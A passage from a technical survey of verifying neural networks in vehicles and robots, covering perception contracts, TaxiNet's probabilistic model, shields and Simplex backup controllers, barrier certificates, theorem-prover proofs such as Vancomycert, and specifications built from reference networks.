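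Tramèr and colleagues call these cases invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change. In the more familiar kind, the answer changes when it should stay the same. They found that defences against the familiar kind make networks less accurate on the invariance-based kind. They trace the problem partly to features of the data that predict the label well and are harder to disturb than the label itself. For example, if every stop sign in a data set stood in front of trees and no other image contained trees, a classifier that looked only for trees would score perfectly on that data and be very robust, but it would still report a stop sign after someone had painted the sign out.

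A similar question applies to the bearing estimator. A 5% change in a few sensor readings is probably noise, and the estimate should hardly respond to it. If the readings change by 40%, the bearing may be failing, and an estimate that barely moved would be dangerous. The proof works the same way in both cases, so an engineer has to decide how large a change can be and still count as noise.

This objection mostly does not apply to small radii. The competition's transformers, for example, have to be robust at 1/255, where each colour value can change by only one step. Nobody would relabel an ordinary photograph after such a change, so any correct detector has to be robust at that radius. Robustness is then a necessary condition in the sense of the previous section. Each violation is an error, and people can agree on that without agreeing on a definition of a stop sign. The exceptions are images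 that people already find hard to label, such as a sign that has almost disappeared in fog, and a developer can leave out the requirement for those.

A guarantee at such a radius does not cover snow, glare or a change of viewpoint, which all alter an image by much more than one step per value. Seshia and colleagues add that robustness is not enough, because some misclassifications matter more than others and their effect on the whole system is often unclear. A car may still stop in time if it misses a stop sign in one video frame and detects it in the next, but not if it misses the sign in every frame until the junction. To tell these cases apart, engineers need to model the car's speed and brakes as well as its detector.

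## Proving the safety of the system around a network, from 2018

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggested specifying the whole car. Engineers can then start from a physical requirement, such as never hitting an obstacle, and work backwards to what the network has to guarantee.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and a short program applies the brakes when the estimate drops to a threshold. The threshold has to allow for the stopping distance, the reaction delay and the network's error:

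    stopping distance         20² / (2 × 8)  =  25 m
    delay of 0.1 seconds      20 × 0.1       =   2 m
    largest distance error                       3 m
    threshold                                   30 m

The proof that the car stops in time starts from the moment the brakes take hold. At most 0.1 seconds earlier, the estimate was still above 30 m, so the true distance was above 27 m. The car has travelled at most 2 m since then, so it has more than 25 m left, which is enough to stop.

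The proof relies on the laws of motion, the braking program and one assumption about the network, that its estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 3 m. Estimates that are too low only make the car brake early. It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that the estimate is at most 30 m whenever the true distance is at most 27 m, so the network's errors at 100 m don't affect the safety proof.

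A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The network's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee the 3-metre error bound. The braking program's contract assumes that bound and a dry road, and guarantees that the car stops in time. The contracts fit together like Hoare's triples, because the braking program assumes the bound that the network guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a contract down does not make it true. Someone still has to show that the network meets the error bound in daylight with a clean lens.

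### Measuring the error bound

A network verifier cannot show this, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that the camera could take 27 m from an obstacle. But engineers can measure the error by driving the car, recording the true distances with a laser scanner, and comparing them with the network's estimates.

Suppose the engineers check 3,000 independent frames and find no violation of the bound. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network breaks the bound in at most about 0.1% of frames.

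This figure applies only to the conditions in which the frames were recorded, so a sample from dry summer roads supports no conclusion about snow. The frames also have to be independent, but neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene. Five minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 3,000 frames, which amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

A limit of 0.1% is also not low for a moving car, because at ten frames a second it permits one violation every 100 seconds on average. Most would be harmless because no obstacle is near, but the proof covers only drives on which the bound holds when an obstacle is near. The engineers would need about three million independent frames without a violation to lower the limit to one frame in a million.

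### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed this approach for vehicles that steer by camera. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each true state x of the vehicle, such as its position and direction. The contract has to meet two conditions:

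    Conformance:  in every state x and every environment within a chosen range,
                  the perception system's estimate lies in M(x)
    Correctness:  the vehicle meets its requirement whenever
                  every estimate lies in M(x)

If both conditions hold, the real vehicle meets its requirement. In the braking example, M(d) contains all estimates from d − 3 to d + 3. Widening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If M(d) allowed errors of 10 m, the car might be only 20 m from the obstacle when the estimate reached 30 m, and it would then crash.

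The chosen range has to include every state the vehicle can reach, but nobody knows those states before analysing the vehicle. Li and colleagues found that they could avoid this apparent circularity by starting with a very rough overestimate of the range, and then use the resulting contract to prove much stronger requirements.

They construct contracts from data. Their algorithm samples states and environments, runs the perception system on them, fits a curve through the estimates, and draws a band around the curve wide enough to include a chosen share of the sample. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then relates the share p̂ of the sample that conforms to the true probability p of conforming. With probability at least 1 − δ,

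    p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the size of the sample. For 3,000 frames without a violation and δ = 0.05, this gives a conformance of at least 97.8%. The calculation above gave 99.9% because it used the fact that there were no violations at all, while Hoeffding's inequality works for any p̂. The inequality also assumes that someone chose the contract before drawing the sample. Since the algorithm fits the contract to the same sample, a careful engineer would measure conformance again on fresh data.

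If the fitted contract is too wide for a proof of correctness, a second algorithm narrows the range of states and environments and tries again. It stops when it finds either conditions under which the proof succeeds or a counterexample. Li and colleagues applied it to an automated landing system, which guides an aircraft down a 3° slope from 2,300 metres out, and to a drone that races through a series of gates in a simulator. Both perception systems are far too large for network verifiers. For each vehicle, the team found conditions under which the vehicle provably meets its requirement if its perception system conforms to the contract. The analysis can also expose dangerous conditions that a pilot can check for, such as a sun low on the horizon.

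A contract can also correct perception while a vehicle is moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a controller that works out which true states are compatible with the current estimate and acts on the riskiest of them. If the estimated distance to an obstacle is 34 m and the error is at most 3 m, the car behaves as if the obstacle were 31 m away. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by 5 miles per hour, where the driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit. According to the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing Mitra's method for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane that year.

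### TaxiNet

Some networks make such large errors that a worst-case contract is useless. Boeing's TaxiNet guides an experimental aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line, in metres, and how far its heading is from the line's direction, in degrees. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the possible headings into three ranges and counted how often the network chose each range on 11,108 test images:

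| True range | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

The network chose the right range for 70% of the images. A worst-case contract would have to permit almost any estimate in any state, and no controller could steer safely under such a contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the frequencies of the network's estimates as probabilities. In their model, when an aircraft's heading is in range 2, the network's estimate has a 51.6% chance of being correct, 37.7% of being 0, and 10.7% of being 1.

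These probabilities replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, the controller steers according to that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft computes the new state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability that the aircraft will ever be more than 8 m from the centre line, which would take it off the taxiway, or point more than 35° away from the line. The size of the model that PRISM checks depends on the number of ranges, not the number of parameters in the network.

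The counts only give estimates of the true probabilities. For example, the network never mistook range 1 for range 2 in 2,101 images (the zero in the table), so the basic model sets the probability of that mistake to zero. By the same reasoning as in the braking example, the data only show with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.14%. The team therefore also computed confidence intervals for the results.

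The team also added a run-time guard that uses rules extracted from the network to recognise images on which the network's estimate is likely to be correct. The guard passed 82.1% of the test images. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. In the model, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%.

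Multiplying probabilities like this is justified only if each image is drawn independently. In the model, the chance of five wrong estimates in a row for an aircraft in range 2 is 0.484⁵, or about 2.7%. But if sun glare causes the first error, it will probably cause the next four, and the true probability could be much higher. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fixed distribution of images and a representative data set. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, building a separate model for each, and analysing runs of 20 steps in either kind of light. This helps only with conditions that people have recorded and thought to separate. Other researchers have replaced the camera with a network that generates taxiway images.

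### Shields and backup controllers

When a network chooses actions, engineers can also stop its mistakes from taking effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed this for networks that learn by trial and error. They used a safety requirement written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment to construct a shield, a verified program that checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation.

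Blocking only those actions that cause an immediate crash is not enough, because a car 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s has not crashed yet but certainly will. The shield has to keep the system in states from which it can stay safe for ever. For a model with finitely many states, a computer can find them as follows:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not violations.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
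3. Repeat step 2 until no more states have to go.

In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the system inside the set, whatever the environment does. For the braking car, a formula gives the same result. At speed v, the car can stay safe if its distance d from the obstacle is at least v²/16. Suppose the car is 26.5 m from the obstacle, still at 20 m/s, and the network outputs the action "keep going". A tenth of a second later, the car would be 24.5 m away and need 25 m to stop, so the shield brakes instead.

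The safety argument does not depend on how the network works, so the network can be any size. But the shield needs the distance as an input. If the distance comes from a camera network, the argument again depends on an error bound that engineers can measure but not prove. Shields therefore work best with simple sensors such as laser scanners.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes two practical problems. Checking every action takes time, and searching for a safe replacement can be too slow for a robot that must act many times a second. The replacement may also be a poor choice for the task, even if it is close to the original action.

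In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If the system approaches the limit of what a simple, verified backup controller can recover from, the monitor gives the backup full control. In the braking example, the network could drive until the estimated distance reached 30 m, when the backup would take over and brake. Zheng and colleagues propose a version for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. It relies on the learned controller for performance and on the monitor, switch and backup for safety.

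HACMS protected its helicopter in a similar way, by isolating a large unverified system from a few verified components. The trusted base of a Simplex system includes the monitor, switch, backup, sensors and vehicle model, but not the main controller. The physical parts of the trusted base are the hardest to get right. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a project on a robot arm for catching space debris. Run-time monitors detected faults researchers had planted, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not suit the physical hardware.

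### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Proving that a system stays safe for ever might seem to require following its motion for ever. A barrier certificate avoids this. It is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

    B ≤ 0 in every starting state
    B > 0 in every unsafe state
    once B ≤ 0, the system's motion never raises it above 0

A system with such a function can never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above 0 on the way. The function serves the same purpose for a moving system as Hoare's invariant does for a loop.

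For the braking car, let B = v²/16 − d, the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance it has. While the car brakes at 8 m/s², v²/16 and d both decrease at the rate v, so B stays constant. In a collision, d is 0 while v is still positive, so B is positive. This short calculation proves, without simulating the car, that a collision is impossible if B is 0 or less when the brakes take hold.

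A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that shows a system settles at its target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps decreasing as the system moves. For example, if a controller halves an aircraft's heading error θ every second, V = θ² falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the aircraft lines up with the taxiway.

Such functions are hard to find for complicated systems, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B or V. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues count these learned certificates among the main ways to verify robot controllers (*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues object that the central part of the safety argument is then another unverified network (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*,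 2026). The objection applies to any learned certificate that nobody has checked. But the conditions on B and V are exact statements about all states in a range, so a verifier can sometimes prove that the network meets them. Tools such as FOSSIL combine training with this check, which gets harder as the certificate network gets larger.

Engineers can also use a barrier function as a shield. At each step, a small optimisation program finds the action closest to the network's choice among those that keep B at or below 0. In all these uses, the certificate is only as reliable as the equations of motion. On a wet road, where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the function above would increase during braking, so it would no longer prove safety.

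### Joining the proofs in a theorem prover

Many automatic tools analyse a network and a vehicle together by computing all the states the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. These sets are slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step. Daggitt and colleagues report that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. A theorem prover can cover any number of steps by induction, but it cannot easily reason about a network's thousands of weights.

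Daggitt and colleagues divide the work between the two kinds of tool. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a mathematical model of the world in which they operate, and Φ the safety requirement for the whole system. The engineer looks for a property ψ of the network such that

    ψ(N) is true, and
    for every function f, if ψ(f) is true, then Φ(W(S(f))) is true

A network verifier proves the first line, and a person proves the second in a theorem prover without needing to know the network's weights.

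Their introductory example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the system changes as follows:

    wind      := wind + shift                       (shift between −1 and 1)
    position  := position + velocity + wind
    reading   := position + error                   (error between −0.25 and 0.25)
    velocity  := velocity + N(reading, previous reading)

Position 0 is the middle of the road, and velocity here means sideways velocity. The property ψ is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output is within 1.25 of (previous reading − 2 × reading).

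To see why this is enough, let p be the car's previous position and q its current one. The car has just moved sideways by q − p. Its next move will be the same, apart from the network's correction and the change in the wind:

    next position = q + (q − p) + N + shift

If the readings were perfect and the network's output were exactly p − 2q, everything would cancel except the shift. But the sensor error counts twice for the current reading and once for the previous one, and the network's output may be off by up to 1.25, so the car ends up less than 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the middle. Its next reading is then less than 3.25, so the condition on the readings still holds and the same argument applies to every later step. If the road extends 3 units to each side of the middle, the car never leaves it.

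Two separate proofs are little use if they concern slightly different properties, for example because one uses metres and the other uses rescaled inputs. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer had already combined a network verifier with a theorem prover in 2024, for problems including aircraft collision avoidance, but they joined the two results by hand. Daggitt and colleagues use the language Vehicle, in which the engineer writes ψ only once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective for the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. The team connected Vehicle to four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra) and proved the crosswind theorem in each.

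None of the four checks the verifier's result. The theorem prover takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so the final theorem depends on Marabou and Vehicle being free of relevant bugs. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace the axiom with a certificate from the verifier that can be checked.

### Vancomycert

The crosswind model moves in discrete steps and uses only simple arithmetic. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a patient whose drug level changes continuously. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then chooses the next dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs and was trained on simulated patients.

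The patient model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

    C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

where ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. With several doses, the model adds up their contributions. The safety property is that this total never exceeds a limit, C_safe, at any time and after any number of doses.

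This property involves exponentials and unlimited time, which Marabou cannot handle. But the height of the peak is always a fixed multiple k of the dose, so a much simpler property of the network is enough. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, then

    c + k · dose ≤ C_safe

Daggitt and colleagues give sample values for this system in which C_safe is 30 and k is about 0.0415. With these values, the network can give at most 241 units when the concentration is 20.

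Marabou proved that the trained network satisfies this condition for every concentration from 0 to C_safe and for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and whose temperature and white cell count lie within set ranges. Because of a limitation in Marabou, the team had to handle concentrations within 1% of C_safe separately. For those concentrations, the amount the network gives must be below a tiny threshold, and the proof counts any amount below it as zero.

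The other half is a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines, by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that each dose reaches its peak by the time the next one is given, so the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling when the network gives a new dose. From then on, they add up to at most c, and the new dose adds at most its peak, k times its size. By the condition on the network, the total stays within C_safe until the next dose. The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal values of ka and ke, but Marabou must recheck the network for each new set of values.

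Most of the remaining doubts concern the patient model. Sirman and colleagues chose the single container because it is simple, and they note that more accurate models of vancomycin use several. The model also assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but for severe infections hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The network receives the concentration with no measurement error. The elimination rate stays fixed, although it depends on the kidneys, which the drug can harm. If elimination slows, each dose reaches a higher peak than the proof allows for.

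The formula for the total also counts only the doses the network has given, not any drug already in the blood at the start, even though the theorem allows a starting concentration of up to C_safe. Adding a term for the initial amount would probably fix this, since the same argument works if that amount only falls.

Even with a correct patient model, the specification would be incomplete. A network that never gave vancomycin would satisfy it, and the patient might die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that training could produce one that meets the specification. They present the system as a demonstration, and it shows convincingly how to connect the proofs.

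### Robots controlled by foundation models

Vancomycert's network is small enough to verify, but the pretrained networks that let a robot follow spoken or written instructions, often called foundation models, are too large. Corsi and colleagues avoid verifying these large networks by giving the final choice of action to a second, much smaller network.

In this design, called FEARL, the foundation model processes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 nodes, receives this list together with readings from simple safety sensors, such as the robot's position or the distances from a laser scanner, and selects the action. A typical requirement is that the robot must not move forward if the scanner detects an obstacle close ahead.

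Only the small network is verified. The requirement must hold for every list of numbers the foundation model could output, even those it produces when it mistakes a wall for a doorway. Nothing is proved about the foundation model itself, including whether it sends the robot to the right place.

The small network does not satisfy its requirements everywhere, so Corsi and colleagues use a program called ε-ProVe to find regions of its input space where it does. At run time, a shield checks the robot's actions only outside these certified regions. The table shows the simulation results.

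| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Indoor robot, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

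The shield prevented every violation, but it sometimes lowered the success rate. With the pretrained robot model, the rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about 1% of the actions.

"Certified" means less here than in a branch-and-bound proof, because ε-ProVe works by sampling. Corsi and colleagues set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations. The shield does not check the certified regions, so it would not catch an unsafe action there. Volume is also a poor measure of how often such an action might occur, because a robot encounters some combinations of readings constantly and others never. The 0.5% could include combinations it encounters every day.

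The team also tried the method on a physical robot indoors, after certifying 77.1% of the inputs at a lower confidence of 97.6%. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never hit anything. Without the shield, it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is good evidence that the shield helps, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

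The guarantee also depends on what the safety sensors can detect. In the simulated indoor task, the scanner sends 11 rays across 180°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a chair leg could stand between them. The small network could then meet its requirement exactly without preventing a collision with the chair.

More rays would solve that problem but would not help with hazards that depend on what an object is. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. A laser scanner measures how far away the cup is, but a formal version of this rule would also need a way to recognise cups and table edges in an image.

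## Specifications that use other networks, from 2019

A specification can use a second network, called the reference network, to recognise cups and table edges. A trained network is a fixed sequence of calculations, so "the reference network outputs 'table edge' for this image" is an exact mathematical statement. A verifier can therefore analyse the reference network together with the network under test, even though nobody can define a table edge.

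### A classifier attached to an inner layer

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Linear inequalities on the output can express "far to the left", but nobody can define "bends to the right" in terms of pixels.

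The team therefore trained a small classifier, h, on images labelled as showing a right bend or not. Its input is not the image itself but the list of values, v, that the image produces in one of the last layers of Audi's network. If t is the rest of Audi's network, from that layer to the output, the verifier has to prove that

    no v in S has both h(v) = "bends right" and t(v) = "far left"

where S is a set containing the values the layer can take. Both h and t start from v, so the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers, which may contain millions of nodes.

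If S included every possible v, it would contain many values that no picture of a road produces, and the proof would usually fail. The team instead recorded the range of each node's values over the training images, such as −0.1 to 0.6, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring nodes. The proof then assumes that no image from the road produces values outside these ranges. A monitor can check this assumption while the car is driving and warn if it fails.

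Cheng and colleagues used images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different lanes and weather, to prove some properties of this kind, including the one about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspected the network itself was the reason. For some other concepts, they could not train a usable classifier. Their classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because Audi's network discards unneeded information before the last layers.

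Because the classifier h reads an inner layer, it can also be wrong whenever the network is. Suppose old lane markings cause the early layers to represent a right bend as a left bend. The rest of the network then steers left, and h, which receives the same values, detects no right bend. The property therefore holds even though the car leaves the road.

The proof assumes that h is correct for every possible image. For an imperfect h, Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it. They claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on the training images. This figure can be misleading because γ is a share of all images. If 2% of motorway images show a right bend and h misses half of those, γ is 1%, but the "99% guarantee" leaves half of the right bends uncovered. The share of right bends that h misses would be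 more informative.

### Learned sets of altered images

A generator can extend local robustness to changes such as fog. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained one on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. Their generator g takes an image x and a list of numbers z, and outputs an altered version of x. The robustness requirement then covers the set

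    S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The ball of radius ε now limits z instead of the colour values.

Wong and Kolter applied 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur and heavy JPEG compression, to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To check whether the learned set left out real corruptions, they searched it for the closest match to each corrupted test image and found a low average error. They then used randomised smoothing, adding noise to z instead of to the colour values.

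Wong and Kolter certified up to 39.4% of test images at ε = 3.9, a radius that includes about half of the corrupted images, but none at ε = 10.2, which includes about three quarters. The corruptions within the smaller radius also tend to be mild. Wong and Kolter report that even a radius of 5 includes motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog, so their certificates did not cover the weather that had motivated much of the work.

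At the larger radius, a network adversarially trained on the learned set classified 55.6% of test images correctly under attack, compared with 17.8% for a network trained directly on the corrupted images. Both accuracies were measured in tests and are not certified.

In another experiment, the generator learned changes in lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. A second network had to identify the material at each pixel, and the team certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius that includes half of the lighting changes. At the largest radius, the worst images had shadows dark enough to obscure objects. Requiring the network to identify those objects would be a mistake like the one with the altered 4.

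### A network in place of the camera

A generator can also replace the camera, which lets a verifier analyse a vehicle's whole control loop. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) did this for a light aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) As in TaxiNet, a network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

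The team trained a generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, all taken along the same 200 metres of runway. Its inputs are p, θ and two more numbers, z1 and z2, which account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs:

    (p, θ, z1, z2) → generator → image → controller → steering angle

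The verification has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any image from the generator could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Mark all cells that are off the runway, then every cell that could lead to a marked cell, and repeat until no more cells need marking.

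Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells cover every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of the right heading reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive for the marked cells on the runway, where the aircraft starts near the edge and pointing outwards, probably with too little time to turn.

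This method avoids one weakness of the probabilistic TaxiNet model, which treated each image as an independent draw. z1 and z2 can take any permitted values at every step, so the proof covers long runs of bad images. But it covers sun glare only if the generator can produce images with glare.

One of the team's attempts at a generator produced only views of the runway between the dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered a view of a dash. To detect such gaps, the team calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. This is a sensible check, but it can reveal only things the generator omits that appear in the training images. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

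Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, treated several steps of the control loop as one large network, which made the analysis more precise because less error accumulates between steps. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also analysed a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels.

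*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to the braking problem with a combination of methods, one of which works backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. The table shows the results for 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds.

| Camera model | Analysis by | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
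|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if the analysis found at least one failing run that starts in it. The car may already be too close to stop in some of these cells. Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the team had not yet analysed.

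The new colour model's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions, whereas z1 and z2 in the older generators have no definite meaning. The new model has 29,000 parameters, compared with the previous colour generator's 3.86 million, and its images match the simulator's more closely. A model that Yuang Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025 is simpler still, but Akinwande and colleagues point out that it produces only one image for each state. A proof using it therefore covers no variation in light or weather.

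To obtain the colour results, the team replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify but less accurate. The replacement's average error in estimating distance was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original. In about ten GPU-hours, the team could verify 120 cells with the replacement and only 10 with the original.

All these images came from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their model matches the simulator, but they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces. Cai and colleagues warn that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

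### Two networks in one formula

Xie and colleagues proposed using a stop-sign detector in place of the missing definition of a stop sign. Let f be a network that drives a car and g a separate network that detects stop signs. The requirement that the car slow down for a stop sign becomes

    { x1 = x2 }
    y1 ← f(x1),  y2 ← g(x2)
    { y2 = yes  ⇒  y1 = decelerate }

This is a Hoare triple whose program runs both networks on the same image. The team extended the verifier Marabou to accept such formulas.

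They used small classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs, not the driving example, and gave the verifier 2,200 tasks. In the task closest to the stop-sign property, g detects one kind of sign, and f must name that sign whenever g outputs "yes". The images were 16 by 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 nodes, and g had three layers of 5.

The verifier proved this property for all 50 pairs of traffic-sign networks, but Xie and colleagues believe the proofs are empty. At such a low resolution, g probably never outputs "yes", which makes any statement about what happens when it does automatically true. An engineer can detect an empty proof by using the verifier to search for any image for which g outputs "yes".

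Every task ended in a counterexample except one, which timed out. The experiments therefore produced no useful safety proof, although the team had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties. The team succeeded in showing that existing verifiers could handle such formulas, which was their aim.

Xie and colleagues also used a reference network to exclude meaningless inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and usually does this well only for inputs like its training data. They required f to classify an image confidently only if the autoencoder's output was within a set distance of the image. With this condition, the team found counterexamples for the digit classifier that resembled digits, instead of the noise-like images found without it. Counterexamples that resemble digits are more useful to a developer who wants to fix the classifier.

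### Concepts described in words

Training a detector for every concept requires many labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, or lists of numbers, and is trained so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. An engineer can therefore specify a concept by writing captions that mention it.

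Their specification language, Con_spec, compares how strongly two concepts are present in an image. For example, a classifier should output "truck" only if wheels are more strongly present than ears:

    predict(x, truck)  ⇒  wheels > ears

To give "wheels" a mathematical meaning, Mangal and colleagues average CLIP's vectors for several captions about wheels. They also fit a linear map that converts the classifier's inner-layer vector v into an approximation, Mv + d, of CLIP's vector for the same image. The condition "wheels > ears" means that Mv + d is closer in direction to the wheels vector w than to the ears vector e. If w and e both have length 1, this is the same as

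    (Mv + d) · (w − e) > 0

This inequality is linear in v, so a verifier can handle it easily without analysing CLIP's large image network. The team demonstrated the method on a classifier for ten kinds of object.

The property concerns the classifier's internal vector, not the photograph. If the classifier represents a photograph of a dog as a truck, Mv + d may point towards wheels. The property then holds even though the photograph shows ears. The trusted base also includes CLIP, the choice of captions and the fitted map.

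### Errors in the reference network

All these methods rely on a reference network that nobody has verified. In the stop-sign example, the theorem states that f slows the car whenever g outputs "yes", but people want f to slow the car whenever there is a stop sign.

If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the specification requires the car to slow down for the balloon, which makes the property harder to prove and could cause unnecessary braking. If g misses a stop sign covered in snow, the specification doesn't require the car to slow down, and the car may drive through the junction without violating it.

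One reply is to measure how often g makes the dangerous error. Once the theorem is proved, f can fail to slow down for a sign only if g misses that sign too, so

    share of signs f fails to slow down for  ≤  share of signs g misses

If g detects the sign in all of 3,000 independent photographs of stop signs, the calculation used for the braking car gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its miss rate in similar conditions, and the same limit applies to f. But an engineer with those photographs could test f on them directly and, if f made no errors, get the same limit without a proof.

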